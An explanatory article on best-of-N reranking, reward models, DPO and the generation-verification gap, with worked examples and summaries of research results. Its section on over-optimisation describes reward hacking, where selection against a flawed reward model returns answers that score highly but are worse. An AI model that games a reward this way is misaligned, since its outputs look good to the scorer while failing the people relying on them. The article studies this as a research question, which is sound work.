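# The generation-verification gap in language models and why reranking with a reward model improves results

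## Reranking, reward models and the two questions about them

A language model answers a prompt by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) after another from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce many different answers, some better than others. In best-of-N reranking, a system samples N answers, a second model or program scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. The model that writes the answers is called the policy, or generator, and the model or program that scores them is called the verifier. A reward model is a verifier that has learned, usually from human comparisons of answers, to score each answer with a single number.

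The top-scoring answer is usually better than a single sample. A common explanation is that checking an answer is easier than producing one, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. They also cite the gap to explain a second use of reward models, training the policy itself. In both cases, the explanation is less certain than its popularity suggests.

### Best-of-N on one problem

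*V-STaR* (2024), a paper on training verifiers for reasoning tasks, includes a word problem in which Andy walks 50 metres from his house to school, returns home, and then walks to the market. He walks 140 metres in total, and the question is how far the market is from the house. One candidate solution doubles the 50 metres for the round trip to school, subtracts 100 from 140 and gets 40, which is right. Another leaves out the walk home, subtracts only 50 and gets 90. Suppose a verifier scores the first solution 0.9 and the second 0.2 (invented numbers). Best-of-2 then returns 40. Reranking doesn't change the policy, which will write the 90-metre solution just as often on the next request.

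The verifier can make many mistakes and still help. A second example in *V-STaR* lists ten candidates with scores from 0.9 down to 0. Five are correct, so a random pick is right half the time. The verifier gives a wrong answer the second-highest score, 0.7, and gives one of the correct answers a zero. But the candidate with the highest score is correct, so best-of-10 succeeds. If the system instead took the highest-scoring of four candidates drawn at random from the ten, it would return a correct answer about 68% of the time.

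Some scoring mistakes can change which answer is returned, though. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Tim replaces a 60-dollar cable package with Netflix at 10 dollars and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each, at 20% off. The sampled solution overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at 8 dollars instead of 16, and concludes that Tim saves 42 dollars instead of 34. A conventional verifier, trained to classify solutions as right or wrong, scored this answer 0.999. A verifier that wrote out its own check of each step before scoring gave it 0.0015. A system using the first verifier could easily have returned this solution even if it had also sampled several correct ones.

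Reranking happens when the user asks for an answer. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that best-of-N leaves the underlying model unmodified, and that chat products sold as "Pro" tiers often apply related techniques that use extra computation on a query. Rejection sampling, a similar method, also trains the model on the selected answers.

### Where the explanation comes from

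Trained verifiers became a standard tool for school mathematics after *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a generator from the GPT-3 family on the problems, drew 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a separate verifier to predict those labels. At test time they drew 100 new solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. Given enough training problems, this improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger, but it didn't help when there were few.

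Cobbe and colleagues gave two reasons for expecting verifiers to help. One was "optionality", meaning that a verifier has several candidates to choose from. The other was "verification being a simpler task than generation in general". These reasons are separate, because a system can have many candidates even on a task where judging them is as hard as writing them.

The second reason has a long history in computer science. A Hamiltonian cycle, for example, is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but nobody knows a fast method that finds such a route in every network that has one. The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can always find a solution quickly if it can check one quickly, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.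 Kurt Gödel raised a version of this question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved on 28 November 2026.

The analogy with language models is loose. P versus NP concerns the running time of algorithms, and a proof either way would not settle whether a neural network needs fewer examples to learn to judge a summary than to learn to write one. People who train models tend to rely on everyday intuition instead. Lambert, for instance, attributes the success of preference data partly to people and AI models finding it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Sometimes the result to be explained is also used as evidence for the explanation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which deals with creative writing, counts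 the fact that best-of-N beats a single draw as evidence that the gap exists.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Most prompts, unlike those in GSM8K, have no answer key, so developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true as of its last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The training record consists of the prompt and the two answers, with the second marked as preferred and the first as rejected, and nobody has to rate how good either answer is in absolute terms.

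To get from such records to a score, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

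The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training then adjusts the reward model so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}))$$

The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training reduces this loss by raising the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

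The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes nothing. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better. This does not affect reranking, because all the candidates answer the same prompt and only their order matters.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

The Bradley-Terry formula leaves open how a network should compute r, and there are two common ways to do it. Both start from an ordinary language model. As such a model reads a prompt and an answer, it builds up a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). Normally the final layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. An explicit reward model instead has a linear layer that turns the hidden state at the end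 of the answer into one number. In the notation of Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, with x for the prompt, y for the answer, h for the hidden state and u for the weights of the added layer, the score is

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x, y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

An implicit reward model has no added layer. Its score comes from the probabilities that the language model gives to the answer itself:

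$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x, y) = \beta \, \bigl[ \log P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) \bigr]$$

Here P_new is the probability that the policy being trained assigns to the answer, P_old is the probability under a reference policy (normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training began), and β is a fixed positive constant. The score is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. If β is 0.1 and the log-probability of an answer has risen from −40 to −35, the answer scores 0.5.

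The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For this reason, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call reward models built from token probabilities "local" in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, and call those that score the whole answer at once "global". An implicit reward model is still a policy, so it can write answers as well as score them, and raising an answer's score makes the model more likely to write it.

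Razin and colleagues stress that the two kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss, and that they differ only in the last step, how they compute the score. Yet several groups have found that implicit reward models tend to be worse at ranking answers they have not seen before, and much of the argument over the generation-verification gap is about why this happens.

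### Training a policy on preferences

Implicit reward models come from direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a shortcut. The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits an explicit reward model and then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns high rewards, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference policy. Mathematically, the best policy for that objective has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then divides by a normalising term Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is expensive to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But turning the equation around gives the reward in terms of the policy, as the implicit score from above plus one more term:

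$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{implicit}}(x, y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from another's. The resulting loss contains only the policy and the reference model, and DPO trains the policy on it without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the updates are largest for pairs that the policy orders wrongly.

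The original form of DPO is offline preference training. It uses a fixed set of comparisons, and the answers in them may come from an older version of the policy or from other models. In online preference training, the policy generates new answers and a reward model ranks them. In a simple version of this, Swamy and colleagues drew 25 answers per prompt from the policy, ranked them with an explicit reward model, and kept the top and bottom answers as a new preferred and rejected pair. Other developers use reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) for the online stage, but Swamy and colleagues applied the ordinary DPO loss to the new pairs and kept the same settings, so the offline and online runs differed only in their training data.

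### Two questions

The first question is why choosing among N answers beats taking one. It arises with any verifier, including a program that tests code and isn't trained on anyone's preferences.

The second question is why a reward model improves a policy that has already trained on the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues used DPO to train a policy that writes short summaries. They also trained an explicit reward model on the same human comparisons, from the same starting model, and used it for a round of online training on top of the DPO policy. GPT-4o judged the new summaries to be better, although no human had supplied any new judgments. This is odd because the policy had already learned from every comparison used to train the reward model, and a policy trained with DPO itself contains a reward model.

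An answer to one question need not answer the other. Reranking works only if the verifier's scores rise with the quality of the candidates, and this can happen in many ways. The verifier might be larger than the policy, have seen more labelled data, or have access to a tool that the policy lacks. None of these can explain the summarisation result, where the two models shared their data and starting point and were almost the same size. The explanation for that result has to lie in how the reward model computes its score or in how the online stage uses it. Even a correct explanation of that kind would not explain why running tests on ten programs and keeping one that passes works better than writing a single program.

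## How selecting among candidates raises quality

Reranking usually helps if a policy's answers differ in quality and the verifier tends to score the better ones higher. With a few assumptions, we can also calculate how large the improvement will be.

### The gain from taking the highest score

Suppose the quality of the answers to one prompt follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s. The verifier's scores are normal too, and the correlation between score and quality is ρ. A verifier with ρ = 1 ranks the answers perfectly, and one with ρ = 0 might as well assign scores by lottery. After rescaling the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the quality of a candidate with score P is

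$$\text{quality} = \text{average} + s\,\bigl(\rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; Z\bigr)$$

Z, which is also standard normal, covers everything about the answer's quality that the score misses. Best-of-N uses only P to choose, so the winner's Z is zero on average, just as it would be for a random candidate. Only the first term in the brackets contributes to the gain:

$$\text{expected gain} = \rho \times s \times M_N$$

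M_N is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) proved the formula and simulated it with 20,000 trials per setting. The simulated gains were all within 0.011 standard deviations of the predicted gains.

For 16 candidates, M_N is about 1.77, so a verifier with ρ = 0.5 gives a gain of about 0.88 s. If the answers were exam scripts with an average mark of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, best-of-16 would return scripts averaging about 69 with this verifier and about 78 with a perfect ranker. The gain is large for a fairly poor verifier, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance in quality.

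Extra candidates add less and less:

| Candidates (N) | Expected maximum (M_N) | Gain at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 s |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 s |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 s |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 s |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 s |

Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 takes about 62 times as much sampling but doesn't quite double the gain. As *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes, M_N never exceeds the square root of 2 ln N and approaches that value as N grows.

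A better verifier can therefore greatly reduce the number of samples needed. A perfect ranker gains 1.03 s from 4 candidates, while a verifier with ρ = 0.5 needs about 31 candidates to match it. For very large N, the number of candidates needed to match a perfect ranker choosing among N grows like N^(1/ρ²), or N⁴ when ρ = 0.5. This approximation is too high at ordinary sample sizes. It gives 256 for N = 4, and Reddy M and Karmakar found it 8 to 24 times too high for N between 4 and 16.

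The formula uses the correlation between score and quality among answers to the same prompt. A verifier might give high scores to all answers on easy prompts and low scores to all answers on hard ones. Its scores would then correlate well with quality over a whole dataset but be useless for choosing among 16 answers to one question.

Real scores also deviate from the normal distribution. Reddy M and Karmakar had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 32 to 48 programs for each coding problem, and language models then scored the programs without running them. The linear correlation between scores and test results was only about 0.12, yet the programs chosen from 32 candidates earned 74% of the reward a perfect verifier would have earned. That figure slightly overstates the judges' skill, because even a random pick earns part of the reward. Giving many programs the same high score lowers the linear correlation,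 but best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. Predictions based on rank correlation had a median error of about 4 percentage points per problem, compared with 79 points for those based on linear correlation.

### Right and wrong answers

Many tasks have only right and wrong answers, and many verifiers only accept or reject. Suppose a policy is right 40% of the time, and a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 32 of the 40 correct ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 32 are correct, so filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 64%.

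Bayes' rule gives the general result. If p is the share of correct answers before filtering, a the acceptance rate for correct answers and b the acceptance rate for wrong ones, then

$$\text{accuracy among accepted answers} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

With the same verifier, the gain depends on how often the policy is right. If the policy is right 90% of the time, accuracy among accepted answers is 96%, a gain of 6 percentage points. If it is right 5% of the time, accuracy rises to about 12%, a gain of 7 points. The gain in the previous example was 24 points, although the verifier multiplies the odds of being correct by the same factor in all three cases, 80/30 or about 2.7. A policy that is nearly always right leaves little to improve, and when a policy is nearly always wrong, most accepted answers are still wrong.

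The comparison also depends on how improvement is measured. If the measure is the share of errors removed, the verifier helps the strongest policy most, removing 60% of its errors, compared with 40% for the middle policy and 8% for the weakest. A larger selection gain on one task than on another may therefore reflect only a difference in how often the policy is right.

With just two candidates, it is easy to see where the gain comes from. If both are right or both are wrong, the choice makes no difference. The chance that exactly one is right is 2p(1 − p). Let q be the chance that the verifier then picks the right one. The gain in accuracy over a single draw works out as

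$$\text{gain from a second candidate} = p(1-p)\,(2q-1)$$

The gain is positive whenever q is above one half. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses this condition to predict whether accuracy will rise at first. If a coin toss settles the cases where the verifier in the example accepts both candidates or neither, its q is 75%, and a second candidate raises the policy's accuracy from 40% to 52%.

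### What selection does and doesn't require

Both gain formulas multiply the variation among candidates (s in the first, p(1 − p) in the second) by the informativeness of the score (ρ in the first, 2q − 1 in the second). If either factor is zero, selection achieves nothing. The variation must be among answers to the same prompt. For example, a policy that always solves half of the problems and always fails on the rest has the same average accuracy as one with a 50% chance on every problem, but reranking can help only the second.

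Neither formula has a term for how hard the verifier was to train. Developers would need less data to reach a given ρ or q if verification were easy, but they could also reach it with a larger verifier or more labels. Selection would work even if the verifier were much harder to train than the generator, provided that someone had managed to train it. So best-of-N beating a single draw is weak evidence that checking is easier than writing, although *Rubric Curriculum RL* counts it as evidence for the generation-verification gap.

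### Selecting by the model's own likelihood

Selection can work without an outside verifier. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the score can come from the policy itself. One such score is the probability the policy assigns to each answer. Choosing the most probable of N samples shifts the output towards answers the policy already favoured, which researchers call sharpening.

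Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time and splits the other 60% evenly among six wrong answers. The right answer is then the most probable one, so best-of-5 selection by the policy's own probabilities returns it whenever it appears among the five samples, which happens 92% of the time. Accuracy rises from 40% to 92% without a trained verifier or labels.

The same procedure can lower accuracy if the policy's most probable answer is wrong. Suppose the policy still gives the right answer 40% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Best-of-5 now returns the right answer only if that wrong answer is missing from all five samples, so accuracy drops to about 3%. Sharpening helps on prompts where the policy's most probable answer is better than its average answer. In the terms of the first formula, probability and quality must be positively correlated.

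A model can compute the probability of a finished answer in one pass, while finding the most probable answer would require searching an enormous number of token sequences. But scoring and generating can't differ in how much data they take to learn, because here one network with one set of weights does both.

In practice, the probability of a whole text works poorly as a score. Each extra token lowers it, which favours short answers, and two solutions with the same final answer may have very different probabilities. Majority voting avoids both problems by counting how often each final answer occurs. Yano and colleagues cite a 2024 result that the error rate of majority voting falls roughly exponentially with the number of samples if the correct answer is more common than any wrong one.

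### Pass@N as a ceiling

A verifier can't return a correct answer that the policy never wrote. Pass@N, the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct, is therefore the most that selection can achieve. If each candidate is correct with probability p, then

$$\text{Pass@}N = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

Pass@N rises quickly with N. A policy that is right 5% of the time has a Pass@16 of 56% and a Pass@100 of over 99%, which can make a weak policy look as if it needs only a little help.

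The verifier's false positives limit how much of this a system can gain. With the verifier that accepts 80% of correct and 30% of wrong answers, 100 candidates from the 5% policy include about 4 accepted correct answers and 28 or 29 accepted wrong ones. The verifier doesn't distinguish between them, so the system has to pick one at random and is right about 12% of the time. More sampling would add both kinds in the same proportion. The selection shortfall, meaning Pass@N minus the accuracy after selection, is about 87 percentage points.

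A verifier with graded scores can get past this limit if its highest scores go mainly to correct answers. Yano and colleagues tested how well real reward models do this. They used an existing set of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs, covering mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. They scored the answers with six well-ranked public reward models and simulated best-of-N by drawing from them 1,000 times for each N. Pass@N climbed rapidly. Accuracy after selection often rose more slowly, and in some settings it levelled off or fell, so the gap between the two tended to widen as N increased.

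Some systems have both a reward model and a reliable check, such as a hidden test suite, but the check takes a lot of resources to run. They can use the reward model to decide which candidates to check first, and stop when one passes. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies how to limit the total resources used. If a higher-scoring candidate is at least as likely to pass as a lower-scoring one, the paper's method uses on average at most 154 times the resources of the best strategy for someone who already knew how scores relate to success.

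That guarantee is very loose, but the method did well in practice. On problems where at least one sample was correct, it used 2.9 times fewer resources for competition mathematics and 5.5 times fewer for programming than the most efficient fixed plan that always succeeded. Dughmi and colleagues also prove that without some assumption linking scores to correctness, there are cases in which any method uses far more resources than the optimum.

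### Too much selection on a flawed score

The formula for normal scores predicts gains that shrink as N grows but never turn negative. With real reward models, quality can eventually fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the best-known demonstration. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model in place of human judges and optimised answers against a second. The second model's scores kept rising, while the first model's scores rose and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

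Even rare reward model errors can make selection return bad answers. If the policy writes a certain bad answer once in 1,000 samples and the reward model mistakenly scores it above everything else, a user will see that answer 0.1% of the time with a single sample, about 1.6% with best-of-16, and about 63% with best-of-1,000. Best-of-N selection can make an answer up to N times as frequent as it is under the policy, and it favours answers whose scores are too high.

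Yano and colleagues describe the process as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If correct answers have the higher average score, they usually win when there are few candidates. With many candidates, only the top end of each distribution matters, and there the more spread-out group has the advantage. For normal scores, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

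$$N^\star = e^{d^2/2}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, c stands for correct and w for wrong, and σ_w is larger than σ_c. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average but the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, N* is about 23. This is a rough estimate that ignores the share of correct answers. Beyond it accuracy declines, and in theory it eventually reaches zero. In the real data, correct answers did have higher average scores, and the scores of wrong answers often varied more. One possible reason is that there are many ways to be wrong, including some that look very polished.

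The decline can be avoided. Reddy M and Karmakar built a small task in which each candidate was a short program made from six arithmetic operations, and its true reward was the share of eight test cases on which its output matched that of a hidden target program. A simple learned verifier scored programs by their length and by which operations and pairs of operations they contained. With this verifier, true reward rose from 0.08 with one candidate to a peak at around 512 candidates, then fell to 0.10 at 2,048. With a verifier that ran the programs, true reward reached 0.83.

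A repeat of the experiment used about 10 billion possible programs. This time, results with the simple verifier levelled off without a clear decline, and results with a stronger one were still improving at 4,096 candidates. But even the stronger verifier achieved a shrinking share of what a perfect verifier would have.

A verifier can overrate outputs that were not optimized to fool it. In the coding experiment with language-model judges, Reddy M and Karmakar searched the ordinary samples for programs that the judge had overrated. On 13% of the problems they counted as informative, they found a program with a judge's score of at least 0.8 and a true score of 0.2 or less. They were looking for the worst mismatches, so best-of-N would not necessarily have returned those programs, but larger samples would contain more of them.

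### When best-of-N is the best method

If N can be too small or too large, the natural follow-up is whether best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any other way of using the same samples and scores. Huang and colleagues approached this by comparing best-of-N with an ideal policy for the prompt. They bound the difference in average reward by two terms. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

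$$\text{shortfall from the ideal policy} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

C measures coverage, which is how many times more likely the ideal policy is, on average, to write its own answers than the actual policy is to write them. ε is the reward model's typical error on the actual policy's answers. The first term falls with N because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second rises with N because selection amplifies the reward model's errors. If C is 10 and ε is 0.01, both terms equal 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the second term alone is 1, which is the whole range of possible rewards.

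These are worst-case figures, and a typical task may go much better. But Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N does deteriorate this way in some cases. When they used a public reward model to select answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy also rose and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

Even with the best N, the bound shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves an error proportional to ε. Huang and colleagues reach that rate with a more conservative algorithm that samples at random among candidates whose scores exceed a threshold, giving more weight to higher scores. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. Best-of-N can match that rate under the stricter condition that no single answer is much more likely under the ideal policy than under the actual one.

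A year later, Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by using different measures. They argue that average reward means little when people only compare answers, so they measure the win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats a single draw from the policy. With a perfect ranker and no ties, this rate is N/(N + 1), or about 94% for 16 candidates, because the extra draw is equally likely to hold any rank among the N + 1 answers. They measure the reward model's error by how often it orders a pair of typical answers wrongly.

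When quality is measured by how often one answer beats another, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The result differs for average reward because a few rare answers with extreme rewards can change an average a great deal but hardly affect how often one answer beats another. The two measures agree on tasks with only right and wrong answers, and a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal for those tasks in both analyses.

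The weak point of best-of-N is tuning N, the number of candidates. The right value depends on the policy's coverage and the reward model's errors, and both can change from prompt to prompt. Sriraman and Block accept that best-of-N still over-optimizes when N is too large, and propose a simple fix: choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of the candidates. With 1,000 samples, for instance, a system could pick randomly from the top 20. Extra samples then do no harm, but the fraction still has to be chosen.

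Yano and colleagues estimate the stopping point for each prompt. Their method splits the scores into a high group and a low group, treats these as the correct and the wrong answers, and stops sampling when, by the formula for N*, more candidates would hurt. This improved accuracy and reduced sampling on data where a reward model had shown over-optimization, but it brought no improvement where accuracy was still rising with N.

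All these difficulties come from errors in ranking. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a verifier that makes no such errors is optimal for best-of-N. It always picks the truly best candidate in a set, so no other verifier can do better on average. The proof holds for every policy and every N, regardless of the sizes of the scores.

Unlike reranking, which uses only the order of the scores, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy according to how much higher some answers score than others. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives almost identical scores to the answers the policy is likely to write, the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that orders nearly all pairs wrongly but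 gives a high score to one good answer can improve the policy quickly.

Another experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, as the policy and a separate reward model to supply the "true" reward. One of the reward models used for training ranked every answer correctly but gave the answers very similar scores. Five others ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly but spread the scores more widely. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. The less accurate models may lose this lead with longer training, because the true reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate reward model and may start to fall. Still, a reward model's success at reranking is not enough to predict how well it will train a policy.

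## What the gap means and where it has been measured

Researchers use "generation-verification gap" to mean different things: the improvement a verifier brings, the improvement it misses, or the idea that judging is easier to learn than writing. A better verifier increases the first and reduces the second, so one paper can report that the gap grew and another that it shrank when both describe the same kind of progress.

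### Selection gain and selection shortfall

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as an improvement in average quality. They take a policy's answers and give more weight to the ones the verifier scores highly, or simply discard everything below a threshold. If J stands for average quality, f for the policy and f_g for the same policy after verifier g has filtered its answers, then

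$$\text{selection gain} = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

On tasks with right and wrong answers, J is accuracy and the selection gain is the number of percentage points that filtering adds.

Song and colleagues also use a relative version, because a policy that is already right 99% of the time can't gain more than one point. For each prompt they divide the gain by the room for improvement, and then average over prompts:

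$$\text{relative gain} = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{\text{quality after} - \text{quality before}}{\text{maximum quality} - \text{quality before}}$$

If filtering raises accuracy on a question from 90% to 95%, the relative gain is 50%, because filtering removes half of the errors. Small changes in accuracy can produce large relative changes on questions that the policy nearly always gets right. A fall from 99% to 98% counts as a relative gain of −100%, because the errors double.

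*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) uses "generation-verification gap" for the selection shortfall, which is Pass@N minus the accuracy of the selected answers. This is the share of prompts on which the policy generated at least one correct answer but the verifier picked a wrong one.

Suppose a single draw is right 40% of the time, the selected answer is right 60% of the time, and at least one candidate is right 80% of the time. The selection gain (60 − 40) and the shortfall (80 − 60) are both 20 points. If a better verifier raises the accuracy of the selected answers to 70%, the selection gain rises to 30 points and the shortfall drops to 10. Their sum is always Pass@N minus the accuracy of a single draw (here 80 − 40 = 40 points), so with a fixed set of candidates, any increase in the selection gain reduces the shortfall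 by the same amount.

A small shortfall can also result from a weak policy. If the policy never writes a correct answer to a problem, Pass@N is zero, so there is no shortfall, however poor the verifier is.

The difficulty gap is the claim that a good verifier is a simpler function than a good generator, so a model can learn to verify from less data. Neither of the two quantities above measures this. Testing it would require comparing how much data or training a model needs to learn each skill.

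The distinction matters because people often cite "the gap" as the reason reranking works. The selection gain can't explain why best-of-N improves results, because it is that improvement. The difficulty gap could in principle explain the improvement, but a positive selection gain doesn't establish that a difficulty gap exists.

### One policy, several verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a real case in which the gain rises and the shortfall falls. They drew 100 answers per question from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, then compared several ways of choosing one answer, including their own system, Weaver.

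Weaver combines 33 verifiers, including reward models and language models prompted to act as judges. It turns each verifier's score into a vote to accept or reject, and gives more weight to accurate verifiers. It infers which verifiers are accurate, without an answer key, from how often they agree. Two verifiers that make mistakes independently will agree on 68% of answers if each is right 80% of the time, but on only 52% if each is right 60% of the time. With many verifiers, there are enough pairs to estimate the accuracy of each one. The method also requires a rough estimate of the share of answers that are correct, which it gets from a labelled 1% of the data.

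The table compares the example above with the averages for this experiment. The single reward model is the one that ranked highest on RewardBench, a public leaderboard of reward models.

| Policy and verifier | Single draw | After selection | Pass@N | Selection gain | Selection shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, first verifier | 40% | 60% | 80% | 20 | 20 |
| Example, better verifier | 40% | 70% | 80% | 30 | 10 |
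| Llama 3.3 70B, one reward model | 68.4% | 72.7% | 91.9% | 4.3 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver | 68.4% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 19.3 | 4.2 |

Replacing the verifier changed both numbers by 15 points, although the policy, the questions and the candidates stayed the same. Any difference in difficulty between answering these questions and checking the answers also stayed the same. Both numbers therefore depend on the verifier as well as on the task and the policy. Using more verifiers was not enough to beat majority voting, which uses no verifier and reached 72.2%. A plain average of the ten reward models that ranked highest on RewardBench reached 69.1%.

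Saad-Falcon and colleagues came closer to measuring the difficulty gap when they trained a network with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined scores. The network kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy, though it is less than a hundredth the size of the policy whose answers it ranks. This suggests that judging these answers doesn't take a very complicated function. But the small network learned from the output of 33 much larger models and specialised in one task at a time, and nobody trained a generator of the same size on comparable data to see how it would do.

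### When a model's two scores disagree

In a fourth usage, the gap is an inconsistency within a single model. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, call it the generator-validator gap. They give Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the words "A poodle is a kind of" and record how likely it is to continue with "mammal". Then they ask it whether a poodle is a mammal and record how strongly it favours "yes" over "no". The model favours "yes", but "mammal" is a fairly unlikely continuation compared with the correct words for other items. The mismatch is reversed for olives. "Fruit" is the most likely continuation of a sentence about what olives are, yet the model answers "no" when asked if olives are fruit.

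Rodriguez and colleagues measure the gap by converting both probabilities to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and computing the correlation between them over many questions and candidate answers. A lower correlation means a larger gap. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation among correct answers only was 0.55 for category membership (such as a poodle being a mammal), 0.33 for synonyms in context, 0.19 for trivia questions and 0.06 for predicting the last word of a passage.

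This measure doesn't show which of the two scores is right, or whether selection would help. Some disagreement is useful for reranking, because if a model's judging score merely copied its generating score, reranking would only favour answers that already had the highest generating scores. Closing the gap can also do harm. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B so that its judgments ranked answers the way its generating scores did, the correlation on trivia rose from 0.19 to 0.57. But the share of correct answers the model accepted fell from 64% to 40%, and it became much worse at producing them. The damage was smaller on other tasks, and training on categories left accuracy nearly unchanged.

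### Selection gain in school mathematics

Most of the systematic measurements of selection gain come from Song and colleagues. They used base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. For each question, they drew 128 answers from a model and had the same model judge each answer once. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for example, the model wrote a short justification and gave each answer a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept only answers that scored at least 8. The selection gain is the accuracy of the answers they kept minus the accuracy of all 128.

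The results for four sizes of Qwen-2 depend heavily on the task. The number before "B" is the parameter count in billions, and gains are in percentage points.

| Qwen-2 model | GSM8K accuracy | Gain | Trivia accuracy | Gain | Sudoku accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
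| 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The gains on GSM8K are small. This may be partly because the models gave high scores. The most common score was 10 for every model whose scores Song and colleagues plotted, so a threshold of 8 probably removed few answers. Best-of-N is much more selective than this filter because it keeps only one answer. The gain also varied with how the researchers asked for a judgment.

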